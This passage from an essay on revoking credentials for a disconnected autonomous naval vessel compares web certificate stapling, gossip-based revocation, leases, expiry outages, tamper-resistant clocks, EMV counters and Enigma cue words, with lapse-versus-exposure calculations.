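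To test browsers, the team obtained a must-staple certificate for its own website and turned stapling off, so a correct browser should have refused to connect. All 16 combinations of browser and operating system asked for a stapled answer, but only Firefox on desktop computers and Android refused to connect when none came. The other 12 combinations accepted the certificate without querying the issuer directly.

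Both web servers the team tested, Apache and Nginx, also had faults. Neither fetched an answer before the first visitor arrived. Apache kept that visitor waiting, while Nginx sent the certificate without an answer, so Firefox would reject it. Apache also kept sending answers after they had expired. If it got an error while fetching a new answer, it discarded the old one even if that was still valid.

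The issuers' servers were fairly reliable. Chung and colleagues queried 536 of them every hour for more than four months from six locations around the world. About 37% had at least one outage, usually lasting a few hours. A two-hour failure at the issuer Comodo affected about 163,000 popular websites. The team did not regard outages as a serious obstacle, since a typical answer is valid for a week and a website can store it.

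Some date errors would matter more at sea. About 17% of the servers gave answers that became valid at the second of the request, so a computer with a slightly slow clock would reject them. About 9% of servers set no expiry date, and one server's answers lasted 1,251 days. A vessel should follow Rivest's first proposition and apply its own freshness limit, whatever the issuer's dates allow.

Sullivan's experience at Cloudflare suggests that competent engineering can overcome many of these faults. Cloudflare fetched answers centrally, well before the old ones expired, and supplied valid ones on over 99.9% of connections. One issuer had made this almost impossible because its answers lasted an hour and it produced each new one only as the previous one expired. After Cloudflare complained, the issuer began renewing them every half hour. A navy should likewise issue each new token before the previous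 one expires.

Must-staple nevertheless failed, which Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* attributes to poor browser support and to website software that created serious risks of downtime. Let's Encrypt had issued 97% of the must-staple certificates in the 2018 study. It rejected most new requests for them from 30 January 2025 and all requests from 7 May. WordPress VIP's *Ending OCSP Stapling Support* (2025) said the hosting service would also stop accepting these certificates and that none of its active customers had one.

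The web's failure to adopt must-staple is weak evidence against tokens for vessels. No single organisation could make every browser and website adopt it, and those that moved first risked downtime for little benefit. A navy writes the rules for its issuer, its officers' equipment and its vessels, so it can introduce all the parts together. It should still run a test like Chung and colleagues', by sending a spare vessel a correctly signed order with no token and confirming that the vessel refuses it.

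### Lists passed between vehicles and other devices

Tokens come with the orders, but a revocation can also travel separately, through people or machines that happen to meet the vessel. According to a message in the mailing-list thread *How many wrongs do you need to make a right?*, credit-card companies in the 1960s distributed revocations on paper, mailing every merchant a monthly booklet of bad card numbers. The booklets and the total risk grew with the number of cards and merchants.

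Ships have similar needs. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, studied revocation for ships' certificates and listed offline support among its three main requirements.

*Distributed Attestation Revocation in Self-Sovereign Identity* (Chotkan, Decouchant and Pouwelse, 2022) describes an earlier design for road vehicles by Laberteaux, Haas and Hu. Roadside radio units send the revocation list to passing cars, which pass it on to other cars. A car that never drives past a working roadside unit can therefore still get the list from traffic. If an attacker jams the roadside units, cars that already have the list can keep spreading it, but a car on an empty road can't receive it.

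Chotkan and colleagues designed a more general system for digital identity documents. It uses gossip, in which devices repeatedly exchange news with a few others. Each issuer numbers its sets of revocations. A device advertises the latest number it has from each issuer, and a neighbour that is missing a set requests it. The neighbour checks the issuer's signature before storing the set and passing it on.

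In a simulation of 100,000 devices, one issuer released 340,000 revocations, and the news reached every device within 160 seconds. The simulated links were fast, with delays of at most 20 milliseconds and an average home broadband speed. In a test with one sender and three phones, two of them emulated, a million revocations took up to 18 minutes, partly because the sender had to resend lost packets. A navy would have far fewer revocations to send, so the amount of data would be a smaller problem than finding a working link.

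Hostile devices in this system can refuse to help or send forgeries, which honest devices discard. But Chotkan and colleagues assume that attackers cannot drop arbitrary messages, and a jammer can. They also acknowledge that attackers could surround a device so that it communicates only with hostile devices. Their remedy is to connect directly to the issuer where possible, but the patrol vessel has no direct connection.

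*EVOKE* (Mazzocca, Acar and colleagues, 2024) reduces the data each device must store to about 1.5 kB, however many devices are in the network. It uses an accumulator, a single value computed from all the valid credentials. Each device carries a witness, a short value that proves its own credential is included. To revoke a credential, the issuer computes a new accumulator without it and new witnesses for all the others. When two devices meet, they compare the dates of their accumulators, and the one with the older version updates.

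The team simulated networks of up to a million devices, in which each device contacted five others at random every hour. When 10% of the devices had missed an update, all of them had it within an hour. When half had missed it, about 96% of the network was up to date after an hour. This result is good but unsurprising, because if half the devices have the news, the chance of meeting none of them in five random meetings is only 1 in 32. News could reach a vessel patrolling alone much more slowly, since it might not have five meetings in a month.

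With a small accumulator, unlike a revocation list, every revocation changes the witnesses of everyone whose credentials remain valid, so a loyal officer who missed the change could fail the check on an updated vessel. If neither device can fetch the missing witness, EVOKE suspends trusted communication between them until one can.

Mazzocca and colleagues point out two limits on what devices can learn from each other. Two devices with equally old accumulators cannot tell that both have missed an update. A compromised device can also offer an accumulator that is newer than the other device's but predates the compromised device's revocation.

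The dismissed officer could try the same trick. Suppose headquarters issued a revocation list at 09:00 on day 10, three hours before the dismissal, and the officer kept a copy. The list is genuine and newer than anything the vessel received at 06:00. If the vessel measures the list's age from 09:00, the officer gains only three hours. If it measures from the list's arrival, the officer could deliver the list on day 11 and make it look new. The vessel must therefore always measure age from the time of issue.

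Relays can also reduce how often devices need to contact the issuer. In *V'CER*, Koisser, Jauernig and colleagues (2022) ran a prototype on an orbiting satellite. In simulations with intermittent connections, their design cut requests for updates from outside authorities by more than 93%. This figure measures the load on the authorities, not how soon a revocation reaches the last device.

How soon the patrol vessel gets the news depends on how often it meets a friendly ship or aircraft that already has it. Suppose such meetings happen at random, once every three days on average. The chance of no meeting in the 20 days after the dismissal is e<sup>−20/3</sup>, or about 0.1%, and the average wait is three days instead of the rest of the mission. If the officer's jammer blocks the news at half the meetings, the chance of not receiving it in those 20 days rises to about 4%. These rates are invented,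 and an officer who chooses the vessel's route can prevent meetings by sending it where nobody else goes.

Relays are a useful addition to tokens but a poor substitute, because a relay may deliver the revocation within an hour but nothing guarantees it. A token requirement sets a firm limit on how long machines will accept the officer's new orders, and a relayed revocation can make them stop sooner.

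### Door locks updated by people's cards

Many electronic door locks have no network connection, so the people who use the doors carry the updates. In a common hotel design, the front desk gives each new guest a card with a later code than the previous guest's. When the new guest first opens the door with this card, the lock stores the later code and stops accepting the earlier one.

Until the new guest arrives, the previous guest's card may still work, so the previous guest could get in without blocking any message. Hotels reduce this risk by also putting an expiry time on the card.

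Some office systems use employees' cards to distribute a list of cancelled cards. A networked reader at the main entrance writes the latest list onto each card, and the offline locks inside copy it when the employee opens a door. The lock on a busy door might receive the list within minutes of the first employee's arrival. The lock on a storeroom that people open once a week could keep accepting a stolen card for days. A thief who avoids the entrance reader still can't easily stop employees from carrying the list to the doors they use.

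The hotel method could work on the patrol vessel. The issuer would number the certificates for the post of commander, giving the dismissed officer number 6 and the successor number 7. The vessel would stop accepting number 6 as soon as it received a valid order under number 7. The successor's first order would also deliver the revocation, even if it came by boat. As with the hotel guest, the method has no effect until that order reaches the vessel.

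### Disc players updated by new discs

Film studios faced the same problem with players that might never connect to a network. AACS, the copy-protection system used on Blu-ray discs, puts the revocation information on the discs. Each licensed player holds a set of secret keys, which it uses with a block of data on the disc to work out the key for the film. When hackers extract a player's keys, the licensing body changes the block on future discs so that those keys no longer work on them.

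Revocation works without the compromised player's cooperation, and anyone who keeps the new block from the player also loses the new film. But discs already sold still play with the old keys, much as standing orders survive the revocation of a commanding key. The update spreads only as new discs reach the shops, and attackers can move faster than that. In April 2007 the licensing body announced that it had cancelled keys used by some computer playback programs. By mid-May, hackers reportedly had a replacement key, about a week before the first discs that used it went on sale.

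Computer disc drives have a further check that is closer to the vessel's situation, because the offline device itself must refuse access. Newer discs carry a signed list of playback programs that the licensing body has revoked. The drive stores the most recent list it has seen and refuses to work with any program on it, even if the user later inserts an older disc. A user can avoid the update by not inserting new discs, but then cannot watch new films on that drive.

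A navy could give its vessels' suppliers and commanders the same role. Every order from a loyal officer, every chart correction and every software update could include the latest revocation list, and the vessel could refuse to use the rest of the package until it had processed the list. To block the revocation, a dismissed officer would then have to block everything useful that the navy sends. The dismissed officer's own packages could still include an old list, so the vessel would need to never replace its list with an earlier version.

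## Short-lived credentials and the cost of lapse

A relayed revocation list stops the dismissed officer only if it reaches the vessel. If headquarters must keep renewing the officer's credential, the credential can expire without any message reaching the vessel. A jammer that blocks revocations also blocks renewals, so the officer's authority expires while the vessel is cut off.

### Leases

Computer scientists developed this idea for file servers. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, considered office computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. A local copy saves time but goes out of date when somebody changes the original. The server could notify every computer of a change, but a notice might not get through. The Andrew file system relied on such notices, and a computer that missed one could use old data for up to ten minutes, until its next routine check.

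Gray and Cheriton proposed granting each copy for a fixed term, called a lease. During the term, the computer can use its copy without checking with the server, and the server will not change the file without the computer's approval. If the computer doesn't answer, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change. In their example, a workstation takes a 10-second lease on a program. It can run the program again 5 seconds later without contacting the server, but after 10 seconds it has to check with the server first. Someone who wants to install a new version while the workstation is unreachable waits 10 seconds at most.

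On the patrol vessel, the lease would cover the officer's authority. Headquarters would renew it at each contact and could end it by refusing to renew. Headquarters would also know when the old key stopped working, even if the vessel was silent. Another officer could then take over without any risk of the vessel having two commanders.

For this to work, headquarters and the vessel must agree on when the lease ends. Message delays and clock errors shorten the term that the holder can safely use, and Gray and Cheriton give a formula for what is left:

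*t*<sub>c</sub> = max(0, *t*<sub>s</sub> − (*d* + 2*p*) − *ε*)

Here *t*<sub>s</sub> is the term the server grants, *d* is the message's travel time, *p* is the time each end needs to process it, and *ε* is an allowance for the difference between the clocks. Over a satellite link, the delays are negligible compared with a 24-hour lease. If a boat takes nine hours to deliver the renewal and the navy allows an hour for clock error, the vessel gets 14 usable hours out of 24. An 8-hour lease would expire before it arrived. Gray and Cheriton point out that such a lease is worse than none, because the server must still wait for it to expire even though the holder could never use it.

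A clock error is dangerous if the vessel's clock runs slow or the one at headquarters runs fast, because headquarters may then think the lease is over while the vessel is still accepting the officer's commands. The opposite errors only make the vessel stop accepting them early.

Burns, Rees and Long (2000), in *Safe Caching in a Distributed File System for Network Attached Storage*, found a way to avoid synchronising the clocks. In their system, computers wrote directly to shared disks, so a computer that lost contact with the server could keep changing files, perhaps without knowing it was cut off. Their method has three steps:

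1. The computer notes the time on its own clock when it sends a request. If the server acknowledges the request, the lease lasts for a period *τ* from that time, not from when the reply arrives.
2. When the server decides that it has lost the computer, it stops acknowledging messages and starts a timer.
3. It waits for *τ*(1 + *ε*), where *ε* is now the largest possible difference between the rates of the two clocks. By then the lease must have ended, because the computer sent its last successful request before the timer started.

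Suppose the vessel requests a 24-hour lease at 06:00 and gets a reply at 06:10. The lease runs from the request, so it ends at 06:00 the next day. If the clock rates may differ by 1%, headquarters waits about 24 hours and 14 minutes after it stops acknowledging requests. A large organisation can easily fail to stop the acknowledgements. If the personnel office dismisses the officer but a communications centre keeps answering the vessel automatically, the lease keeps renewing.

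Burns and colleagues also considered telling the disks to refuse the isolated computer. That alone was not enough, because the computer could keep giving its own users old data.

### Lapse and exposure on the patrol vessel

A lease that expires without renewal leaves the vessel in a state of lapse. How often this happens depends on the length of the lease, *L*, and the average gap between contacts, *m*, which is 12 hours here. The calculations below assume that:

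- contacts arrive at random, so a long silence makes the next contact no more or less likely;
- every contact renews the lease for the full *L* hours;
- the clocks are right;
- the navy revokes the key at a moment unrelated to the timing of contacts.

They also ignore the first few days of the mission, when the lease is fresh from port.

The vessel is in lapse whenever it has had no contact for more than *L* hours. With random contacts, the probability of this at any given moment is

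share of time lapsed = e<sup>−*L*/*m*</sup>

Now suppose the navy revokes the key and contact continues as usual. The officer loses command at the next contact, which delivers the revocation, or when the lease ends, whichever comes first. For the officer to have command *t* hours after the revocation, two independent things must be true. The vessel must have had no contact in those *t* hours, which has probability e<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>. The last renewal must also have come less than *L* − *t* hours before the revocation, which has probability 1 − e<sup>−(*L*−*t*)/*m*</sup>. Multiplying these and adding up over all values of *t* gives the average exposure:

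∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*L*</sup> e<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>(1 − e<sup>−(*L*−*t*)/*m*</sup>) d*t* = *m*(1 − e<sup>−*L*/*m*</sup>) − *L*e<sup>−*L*/*m*</sup>

If the officer starts jamming at the moment of revocation, there is no further contact, so the first probability becomes 1. The average exposure is then

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*L*</sup> (1 − e<sup>−(*L*−*t*)/*m*</sup>) d*t* = *L* − *m*(1 − e<sup>−*L*/*m*</sup>)

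| Lease length | Share of time lapsed | Lapses per 30-day mission | Average exposure, normal contact | Average exposure, jammed | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 13.5% | 8 | 7.1 hours | 13.6 hours | 24 hours |
| 48 hours | 1.8% | 1 | 10.9 hours | 36.2 hours | 48 hours |
| 72 hours | 0.25% | 0.15 | 11.8 hours | 60.0 hours | 72 hours |
| No expiry | 0% | 0 | 12 hours | rest of mission | rest of mission |

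Lapses last 12 hours on average, regardless of lease length. The lapse figures match those for freshness limits because both rules depend on the time since last contact.

Leases make little difference while the link works, because the average exposure without one is only 12 hours. They matter when the officer jams the link. In the running example, the last renewal came six hours before the dismissal, so the officer would keep command for 18, 42 or 66 hours under the three leases, compared with 480 hours without a lease.

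Leases also remove the advantage of jamming early, because every hour of jamming before the dismissal uses up an hour of the officer's authority.

The lapse figures depend heavily on the assumption of random contact. Under the earlier pattern of nine 4-hour gaps followed by one of 84 hours, a vessel with a 72-hour lease spends 10% of its time in lapse, 40 times the figure in the table. A navy should estimate lapse from the gaps in its own contact logs instead of an average.

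### Choosing the length of a lease

A rough cost calculation can help to choose *L*. Let *T* be the length of the mission, 720 hours, and *q* the chance that it includes a dismissal followed by jamming. Suppose an hour under a dismissed officer does *k* times as much harm as an hour in lapse. Measured in hours of lapse, the expected cost of a mission is

*T*e<sup>−*L*/*m*</sup> + *qk*[*L* − *m*(1 − e<sup>−*L*/*m*</sup>)]

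A longer lease reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest length:

*L* = *m* ln(1 + *T*/(*mqk*))

If one mission in 1,000 ends in such a dismissal, the invented figure used earlier, the best lease is about 77 hours for a *k* of 100, 49 hours for 1,000 and 23 hours for 10,000. Because of the logarithm, even a very rough estimate of the harm gives a usable answer. The navy could also grant separate leases for separate powers, such as a day for firing weapons and three days for changing course, and renew both with one message.

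In the formula, harm builds up hour by hour, but a single order to fire does its damage at once. The formula also leaves out enemies who jam a loyal officer's vessel, and including them would favour longer leases.

### Disabling a fleet by waiting

An enemy with no key can use leases against the navy by jamming the link until they expire. If the jamming covers a whole fleet, the share of vessels in lapse after *t* hours is e<sup>−(*L*−*t*)/*m*</sup>, up to *t* = *L*. With 24-hour leases, 37% of the fleet is in lapse after 12 hours, 61% after 18 and all of it after 24. With 72-hour leases, only 2% is in lapse after 24 hours, 14% after 48 and all of it after 72.

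Under enemy jamming, a dismissed officer keeps command for an average of 13.6, 36.2 or 60.0 hours, and a loyal officer is cut off after the same average time. The times are equal because the vessel can't distinguish the two cases, so shortening the lease reduces both by the same amount.

A longer lease forces the enemy to keep jamming, which gives the navy more time to locate the jammer or send a renewal by boat. The damage from a lapse also depends on what the lease covers. If it covers only new orders, the vessel continues its patrol after a lapse. If it also covers standing orders, the enemy can stop the patrol, and the designers must have given the vessel something safe to do instead.

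Leases also give great power to whoever controls renewal. With revocation lists, plotters who seized headquarters would have to get a message to each vessel, and a vessel out of contact would keep obeying its loyal commander. With leases, they could simply let that commander's credentials expire and renew only those of officers who cooperate. As with tokens, an attack on the issuing office could also disable the whole fleet, here within *L* hours.

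An ordinary outage at the issuer has the same effect on a smaller scale. Malone, in *Good certificates die young*, describes software that issues 24-hour certificates and starts renewing them after 16 hours, so the issuer can be down for 8 hours before any expire. If certificates lasted only a couple of minutes, the issuer would have to be running almost all the time. Malone, whose company sells such software, calls refusing to renew a certificate "passive revocation". He warns that a thief with the private key can request a renewal just as the owner can, so somebody still has to tell the issuer to refuse.

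### Shorter certificates on the web

The common rules for web certificates originally let them last 60 months. In April 2025 the issuers and browser makers voted to reduce the limit from 398 days to 47 in stages. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 issuers voted in favour, none voted against and five abstained, and that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla supported the change. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

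The ballot argues that a certificate records what was true on the day of issue, so it becomes less reliable with age. Revocation requires several parties to act, and some fail to act even when the rules set a deadline. Expiry needs no further action by the issuer, and the CA/Browser Forum calls its enforcement "incredibly reliable". Malone notes that most software outside browsers ignores revocation by default but does check expiry dates. This favours leases on a vessel whose software resembles those programs. Designers should still test whether the vessel's software enforces expiry, because some embedded software, including the Secure Boot firmware in PCs, generally ignores expiry dates.

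Let's Encrypt is shortening certificate lifetimes slightly earlier than the rules require. It plans to cut its default from 90 days to 64 on 10 February 2027 (*64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027*, 2026) and to 45 on 16 February 2028 (*Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*, 2025).

Website owners can already choose Let's Encrypt certificates that last 160 hours. McPherrin (2026) announced them in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* and gave the unreliability of revocation as a reason to use them. Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default, because many owners have not fully automated renewal. In July 2026, the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

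The certificate lifetimes allowed on the web are too long for the patrol vessel. A 47-day certificate would outlast the mission. A 160-hour certificate renewed at 06:00 on day 10 would remain valid until 22:00 on day 16, which is 154 hours after the dismissal.

Ristić explains in *Consider Short-Lived Certificates* that web certificates lasting up to seven days carry no revocation information. The navy should not copy this, because a vessel that relied on expiry alone would keep obeying the officer until the lease ended, even if it had a working link. With a 48-hour lease, the average exposure under normal contact would rise from 10.9 to 36.2 hours.

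The usual renewal schedule would also work badly at sea. Let's Encrypt advises renewing a certificate after about two-thirds of its life, which is sensible for a server that can reach the issuer at any time. A vessel with a 24-hour lease would ignore every contact in the first 16 hours and then have only 8 hours to find another, which it would fail to do 51% of the time. If it renewed at every contact, only 13.5% of its leases would lapse.

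The new limits apply to website certificates, not to issuers' signing keys, so they would have done little about eMudhra's weak issuing keys. Short leases for officers have the same gap, because a thief with the issuer's key can sign new leases.

### Credentials for software agents

Standards for software agents also favour short-lived credentials. Many agents use OAuth, a system in which a server gives a program an access token to present with each request. The 2025 authorization rules for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, were based on OAuth and recommended short-lived access tokens to limit the damage from leaks.

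When an access token expires, the agent can use a longer-lived refresh token to get another. Anyone who steals the refresh token can do the same. RFC 9700, the OAuth security guidance published in January 2025, requires protection for refresh tokens issued to programs that cannot keep a secret of their own. The server must either tie the refresh token to a key that the program holds or replace the token each time the program uses it. With replacement, if the thief and the owner both use the same token, the server receives it twice but cannot determine which of them is the thief, so it cancels the current token and the owner has to log in again.

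Short credential terms are little burden for an agent that is always online, because renewal takes a fraction of a second. The machine that has to refuse an expired token is also usually a connected server, so the agent is more like a vessel showing its credential to a port than one checking an officer's orders.

### Outages caused by expiry

Expiry has also shut down working systems by accident. At 04:30 on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in Ericsson software that managed data connections for the British mobile network O2. *O2 network outage* (2019), by the regulator Ofcom, found that the disruption lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, as well as people on other networks that used its equipment. Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018) reports that the fault also affected SoftBank customers in Japan.

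Ericsson had written the certificate into the software without telling O2. O2's acceptance tests were not designed to find such a fault, and Ofcom concluded that O2 had broken no rules. The engineers took about 12 hours to find a fix, then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network. With the 24-hour certificates that Malone describes, an issuer that needed 12 hours to recover would have exceeded its 8-hour margin.

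The Firefox outage of May 2019 began when an intermediate certificate that Mozilla used to sign add-ons expired. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains that nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons depended on it. Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary* reports that 40 to 50% of Firefox users had add-ons. The failures spread over a day because each copy of Firefox checked its add-ons about once every 24 hours.

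Mozilla knew the certificate was about to expire and had already made a replacement. Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, found that the team running the signing service believed Firefox did not check certificate dates. The team that wrote the checking code knew Firefox ignored the dates on each add-on's own certificate, but might not have realised that it still checked those on the intermediate certificate. Saint-Andre and Miller recommend testing with clocks set to future dates. A navy could do this before departure by running a copy of the vessel's software with its clock set to each day of the mission.

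Mozilla issued a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old one, which made the add-ons' existing signatures valid again. An engineer had to drive to the secure site where Mozilla kept the root key offline, and the first few attempts produced the wrong certificate. The fix went out in less than 9 hours and took another 6 to 12 to reach most users. Some users lost data stored by their add-ons.

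The same thing could happen to a fleet. Each vessel's lease runs from its last contact, so the leases expire at different times, but all of them may depend on one issuer's certificate. If that certificate expires on day 20, every remaining lease ends then. Before departure, the navy should make sure that every certificate above the officer's will outlast the mission. If it misses one, it could use Mozilla's repair and send each vessel a single new issuer certificate.

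In March 2025, the same kind of failure hit Google's second-generation Chromecast and Chromecast Audio, which play internet media on televisions and speakers. *Your Chromecast might work again* (Gülen, 2025) attributes the failure to a ten-year certificate that Google had let expire. Many owners saw a message that their device was untrusted. Some tried a factory reset, the obvious remedy according to *Chromecast chaos* (Cluley, 2025), but then could not set the device up again.

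Google began sending new firmware on 13 March, four days after the failure, and said the next day that it should reach all users (Google, 2025). People who had reset their devices also needed a new version of Google's phone app, which was not available to everyone until 20 March. The firmware moved the devices to a new issuing certificate that expires in 2045.

These accidents are weak evidence against short leases. At least two of the three certificates had lasted for years, so their owners had little practice replacing them. If a vessel renews its lease 60 times a mission, a faulty renewal procedure would show up early.

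But Google could repair the Chromecasts only because they still accepted firmware updates after the certificate expired. A vessel whose lease has lapsed must likewise still accept a renewal from headquarters. If its software won't open a connection without a valid lease, losing contact for too long could cut it off permanently.

Some Chromecast owners reported on Google's support forum that they got past the failed check by setting their phones to a date before 9 March. Turning back the patrol vessel's clock would defeat a lease just as it defeats a freshness limit.

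## Revocation conditions loaded before departure

A lease works under jamming because the vessel can measure the time since its last renewal by itself. It can also count orders, work out its position, read the date and listen for a word agreed in advance. A revocation condition is any test of this kind, stored on board before departure, that ends a key's authority when the test succeeds.

A disconnected vessel cannot detect a dismissal in an office ashore, so its designers have to choose a revocation condition that it can measure.

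### Clocks

Ordinary clock error is a minor problem for a lease measured in hours. A cheap quartz clock may be off by 20 parts per million, or about 52 seconds over a 30-day mission. Even if heat or cold made the error ten times worse, it would stay under nine minutes.

False satellite time can do far more damage. Ships commonly set their clocks from navigation satellites, and civilian GPS signals carry no signature, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them. Military signals are encrypted and much harder to forge, but an enemy can still jam them or rebroadcast a delayed copy. Large errors can also happen without an attacker. The GPS week number returns to zero every 1,024 weeks, most recently in April 2019, and a receiver with outdated software can then show a date almost 20 years in the past.

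The vessel's own clock is good enough to catch such jumps. If the designers let satellite signals move the clock by no more than one second an hour, an attacker could push it back by at most eight minutes in 20 days.

Power loss is harder to handle. If the clock's backup battery fails or somebody removes it, the clock may restart at a factory default date, and an expired lease will look current again. The usual defence is a one-way counter, a number in protected hardware that software can raise but not lower. Many computers have counters like this in a security chip called a TPM. An attacker cannot lower the count by deleting a counter and making a new one, because the chip starts the new one above the highest value any earlier one reached.

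The vessel could save the time in such a counter every ten minutes, or 4,320 times in 30 days. After a restart, it would reject any time earlier than the saved one. This prevents rollback but does not show how long the power was off. Someone on board who cut the power for 20 hours a day could make a 24-hour lease last six days. The vessel should therefore end every lease if it loses its clock, even though a flat battery would then cut off a loyal officer.

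A one-way counter can also make a false time permanent. If the vessel saved a forged 2040 date, every certificate on board would expire at once, and no later correction could undo it. Only the vessel's own clock and time signed by headquarters should raise the counter.

### Signed time

If headquarters never signs a future time, a signed time message proves that the time is at least as late as it states. An attacker may have delayed the message, so the vessel can include a random number in its request for the time, as in a fresh online status check. The true time then lies between the signed time and the signed time plus the length of the exchange. Lam and Gollmann (1992), in *Freshness Assurance of Authentication Protocols*, point out that this method replaces trust in clocks with extra communication, which a jammed vessel cannot carry out.

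They also describe a circular dependency in which securing a clock over a network requires keys, but the protocols that distribute keys may depend on clocks. After a power failure, a wrong date might make the vessel reject the certificate of the server that could correct the date. The navy can avoid the problem by installing a separate public key for time messages and exempting it from date checks.

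*Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann et al., 2024) presents a scheme for cars that doesn't need a trustworthy clock in the car. The cars exchange signed warnings about traffic and road conditions. Each car has a protected chip that holds its signing keys, and an attacker may control everything else.

1. A central authority regularly broadcasts a heartbeat, a signed message that contains the time and a short list of credentials to revoke.
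2. The chip moves its own time forward to match the heartbeat. Nothing else advances the chip's time, and nothing moves it back.
3. If the list includes one of the chip's credentials, the chip stops signing.
4. The chip stamps its own time on every message it signs. Other cars discard any message that is older than a fixed limit, *T*.

A driver who blocks the heartbeats to avoid the third step also stops the chip's time, so the car's messages soon look stale to everyone else. If the chip later receives any message stamped more than *T* ahead of its own time, it revokes itself.

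Scopelliti and colleagues used an automated prover to show that revocation always takes effect within 2*T*. The bound is 2*T* because other cars accept messages for *T* after the chip's time stops, and their own time may lag by up to *T*. They tried values of *T* from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, so the worst case ranged from one minute to 30 minutes. With a shorter *T*, honest cars that lose coverage revoke themselves more often, and the authority then has to restore them.

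The scheme would fail on the patrol vessel because the jammed machine is the one checking the messages. The vessel needs a clock that keeps running without heartbeats. If its time advanced only with heartbeats, it would stay at 06:00 on day 10, and any order stamped with that time would look fresh until the end of the mission.

If the officer's key existed only inside such a chip, headquarters could stop the heartbeats, and the officer's orders would then look old against the vessel's running clock. This would not stop an officer who has copied the key and can stamp any time on an order.

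### Counting orders

Payment cards have used counters for this purpose for decades. Under EMV, the common standard for chip cards, a shop's terminal can sometimes accept a card without contacting the bank. The bank limits its risk as follows:

1. The card's chip numbers each transaction and remembers the number of the last one that went online.
2. The difference between the two numbers is the count of transactions since the bank last checked the card.
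3. The bank stores a lower and an upper limit on the card.
4. Above the lower limit, the terminal normally contacts the bank if it can. Above the upper limit, it normally declines the payment if it cannot.

Suppose the limits are 5 and 10, the card's last online transaction was number 205, and the current one is 212. The count is 7, so a terminal in a connected shop will contact the bank, while one on an aircraft without a link can still accept the card. The count restarts when the bank approves a transaction online. If the owner has reported the card stolen, the bank can send a command to block it during the same online contact.

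Two limits would also suit the patrol vessel. At the lower limit, it could try every radio it has, and even move to a place with better reception, while still accepting orders. It would refuse orders only at the upper limit.

The earlier objection to use limits was that a patient officer can ration orders and may need only one to do harm. Many payment cards address a similar problem by limiting the total spent offline as well as the number of payments. The navy could count a change of course as one point and a weapons order as ten, and allow 20 points between contacts. This limits the damage better than a simple count of orders, although someone has to decide in advance how dangerous each kind of order is.

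The vessel must keep the count in a one-way counter, or a restart could restore the allowance. It should count only orders that pass the signature check, since otherwise anybody with a radio could use up the allowance by sending invalid orders. A false trigger is most likely in an emergency, when a loyal officer sends many orders in a short time. Because each vessel keeps its own count, a dismissed officer with authority over ten vessels would have ten allowances.

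### Place

A place condition ends the officer's authority outside a stored area. This makes the vessel harder to steal but does not stop a dismissed officer from misusing it inside the area.

A system usually gets its position from the same satellites as its time, so false signals can corrupt both. In 2013 a University of Texas team, with the owner's permission, used false GPS signals to turn a yacht off course in the Mediterranean without setting off an alarm. In 2017 about 20 ships in the Black Sea received satellite positions that placed them at an airport.

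A dismissed officer would use false signals to make the vessel appear to be inside its area while it sailed away. An enemy without a key would use them to make it appear to be outside, so that it stopped obeying its loyal commander. A second source of position, such as an inertial navigator, helps against both. It tracks the vessel's position by adding up its measured movements and needs no outside signal, but its error grows, and a good one might drift about a mile a day. Many navigation systems constantly correct the inertial position from satellites, which would let false signals corrupt it, so the vessel should keep an uncorrected copy for comparison.

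Some false triggers involve no deception. A loyal officer may have to take the vessel across the boundary to avoid a storm or to help a ship in distress. Outside the area, the vessel should still accept at least an order to turn back.

### Dates fixed by law

Some authority ends on a date known in advance. A US president's term, for example, ends at noon on 20 January. If the president held a commanding key, its certificate could expire at that moment even if the system were being jammed.

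The vessel may leave before anyone knows who the successor is. The navy can still install the public key for the next term and have a custodian keep the private key until there is a lawful winner. That makes the custodian a target, and if the result is disputed, the custodian might decide who takes power by choosing who gets the key.

The legal end of a term can also change. Volodymyr Zelensky's five-year term as president of Ukraine would have ended in May 2024, but Ukrainian law does not allow elections under martial law, and he remained in office. A system loaded in 2021 with that expiry date would have stopped obeying its lawful commander during the war. The legal end of a term is therefore a good revocation condition only if the vessel can accept an extension signed by a body other than the person whose term is ending.

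### The German navy's cue words

In the Second World War, the German navy prepared for captured keys with a procedure called *Stichwort*, or cue word. Its ships and submarines encrypted messages on Enigma machines, using a printed list of daily settings. An enemy who captured a list could read messages until the list ran out, and the navy could not quickly deliver a new one to a submarine in the Atlantic.

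*Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States Department of the Navy* (2014) quotes an account of the procedure from a history of the codebreakers' work. In its example, every holder of a machine had a sealed envelope marked PERSEUS. When headquarters suspected a capture, it broadcast an order to use PERSEUS. The operators opened their envelopes, found the word DANZIG inside, and altered each day's printed settings with its letters:

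1. D is the fourth letter of the alphabet, so they added 4 to the number of each wheel, counting round from 8 to 1. Wheels 2, 7 and 5 became 6, 3 and 1.
2. They used A, N and Z to shift the three ring letters by 1, 14 and 26 places. BYL became CML.
3. I is the ninth letter, so they moved every letter on the plugboard nine places. A plug joining A and F now joined J and O.

The broadcast could be short, and it did not matter if the enemy heard it, because the secret was already on board. But the codebreakers considered the new settings weak. Someone who had the printed list and understood the procedure had to try only 8 wheel orders and 26 plugboard arrangements, compared with 336 wheel orders and about 140 million million plugboard arrangements for a completely unknown key. An enemy who captured the envelope along with the list would not have had to try any.

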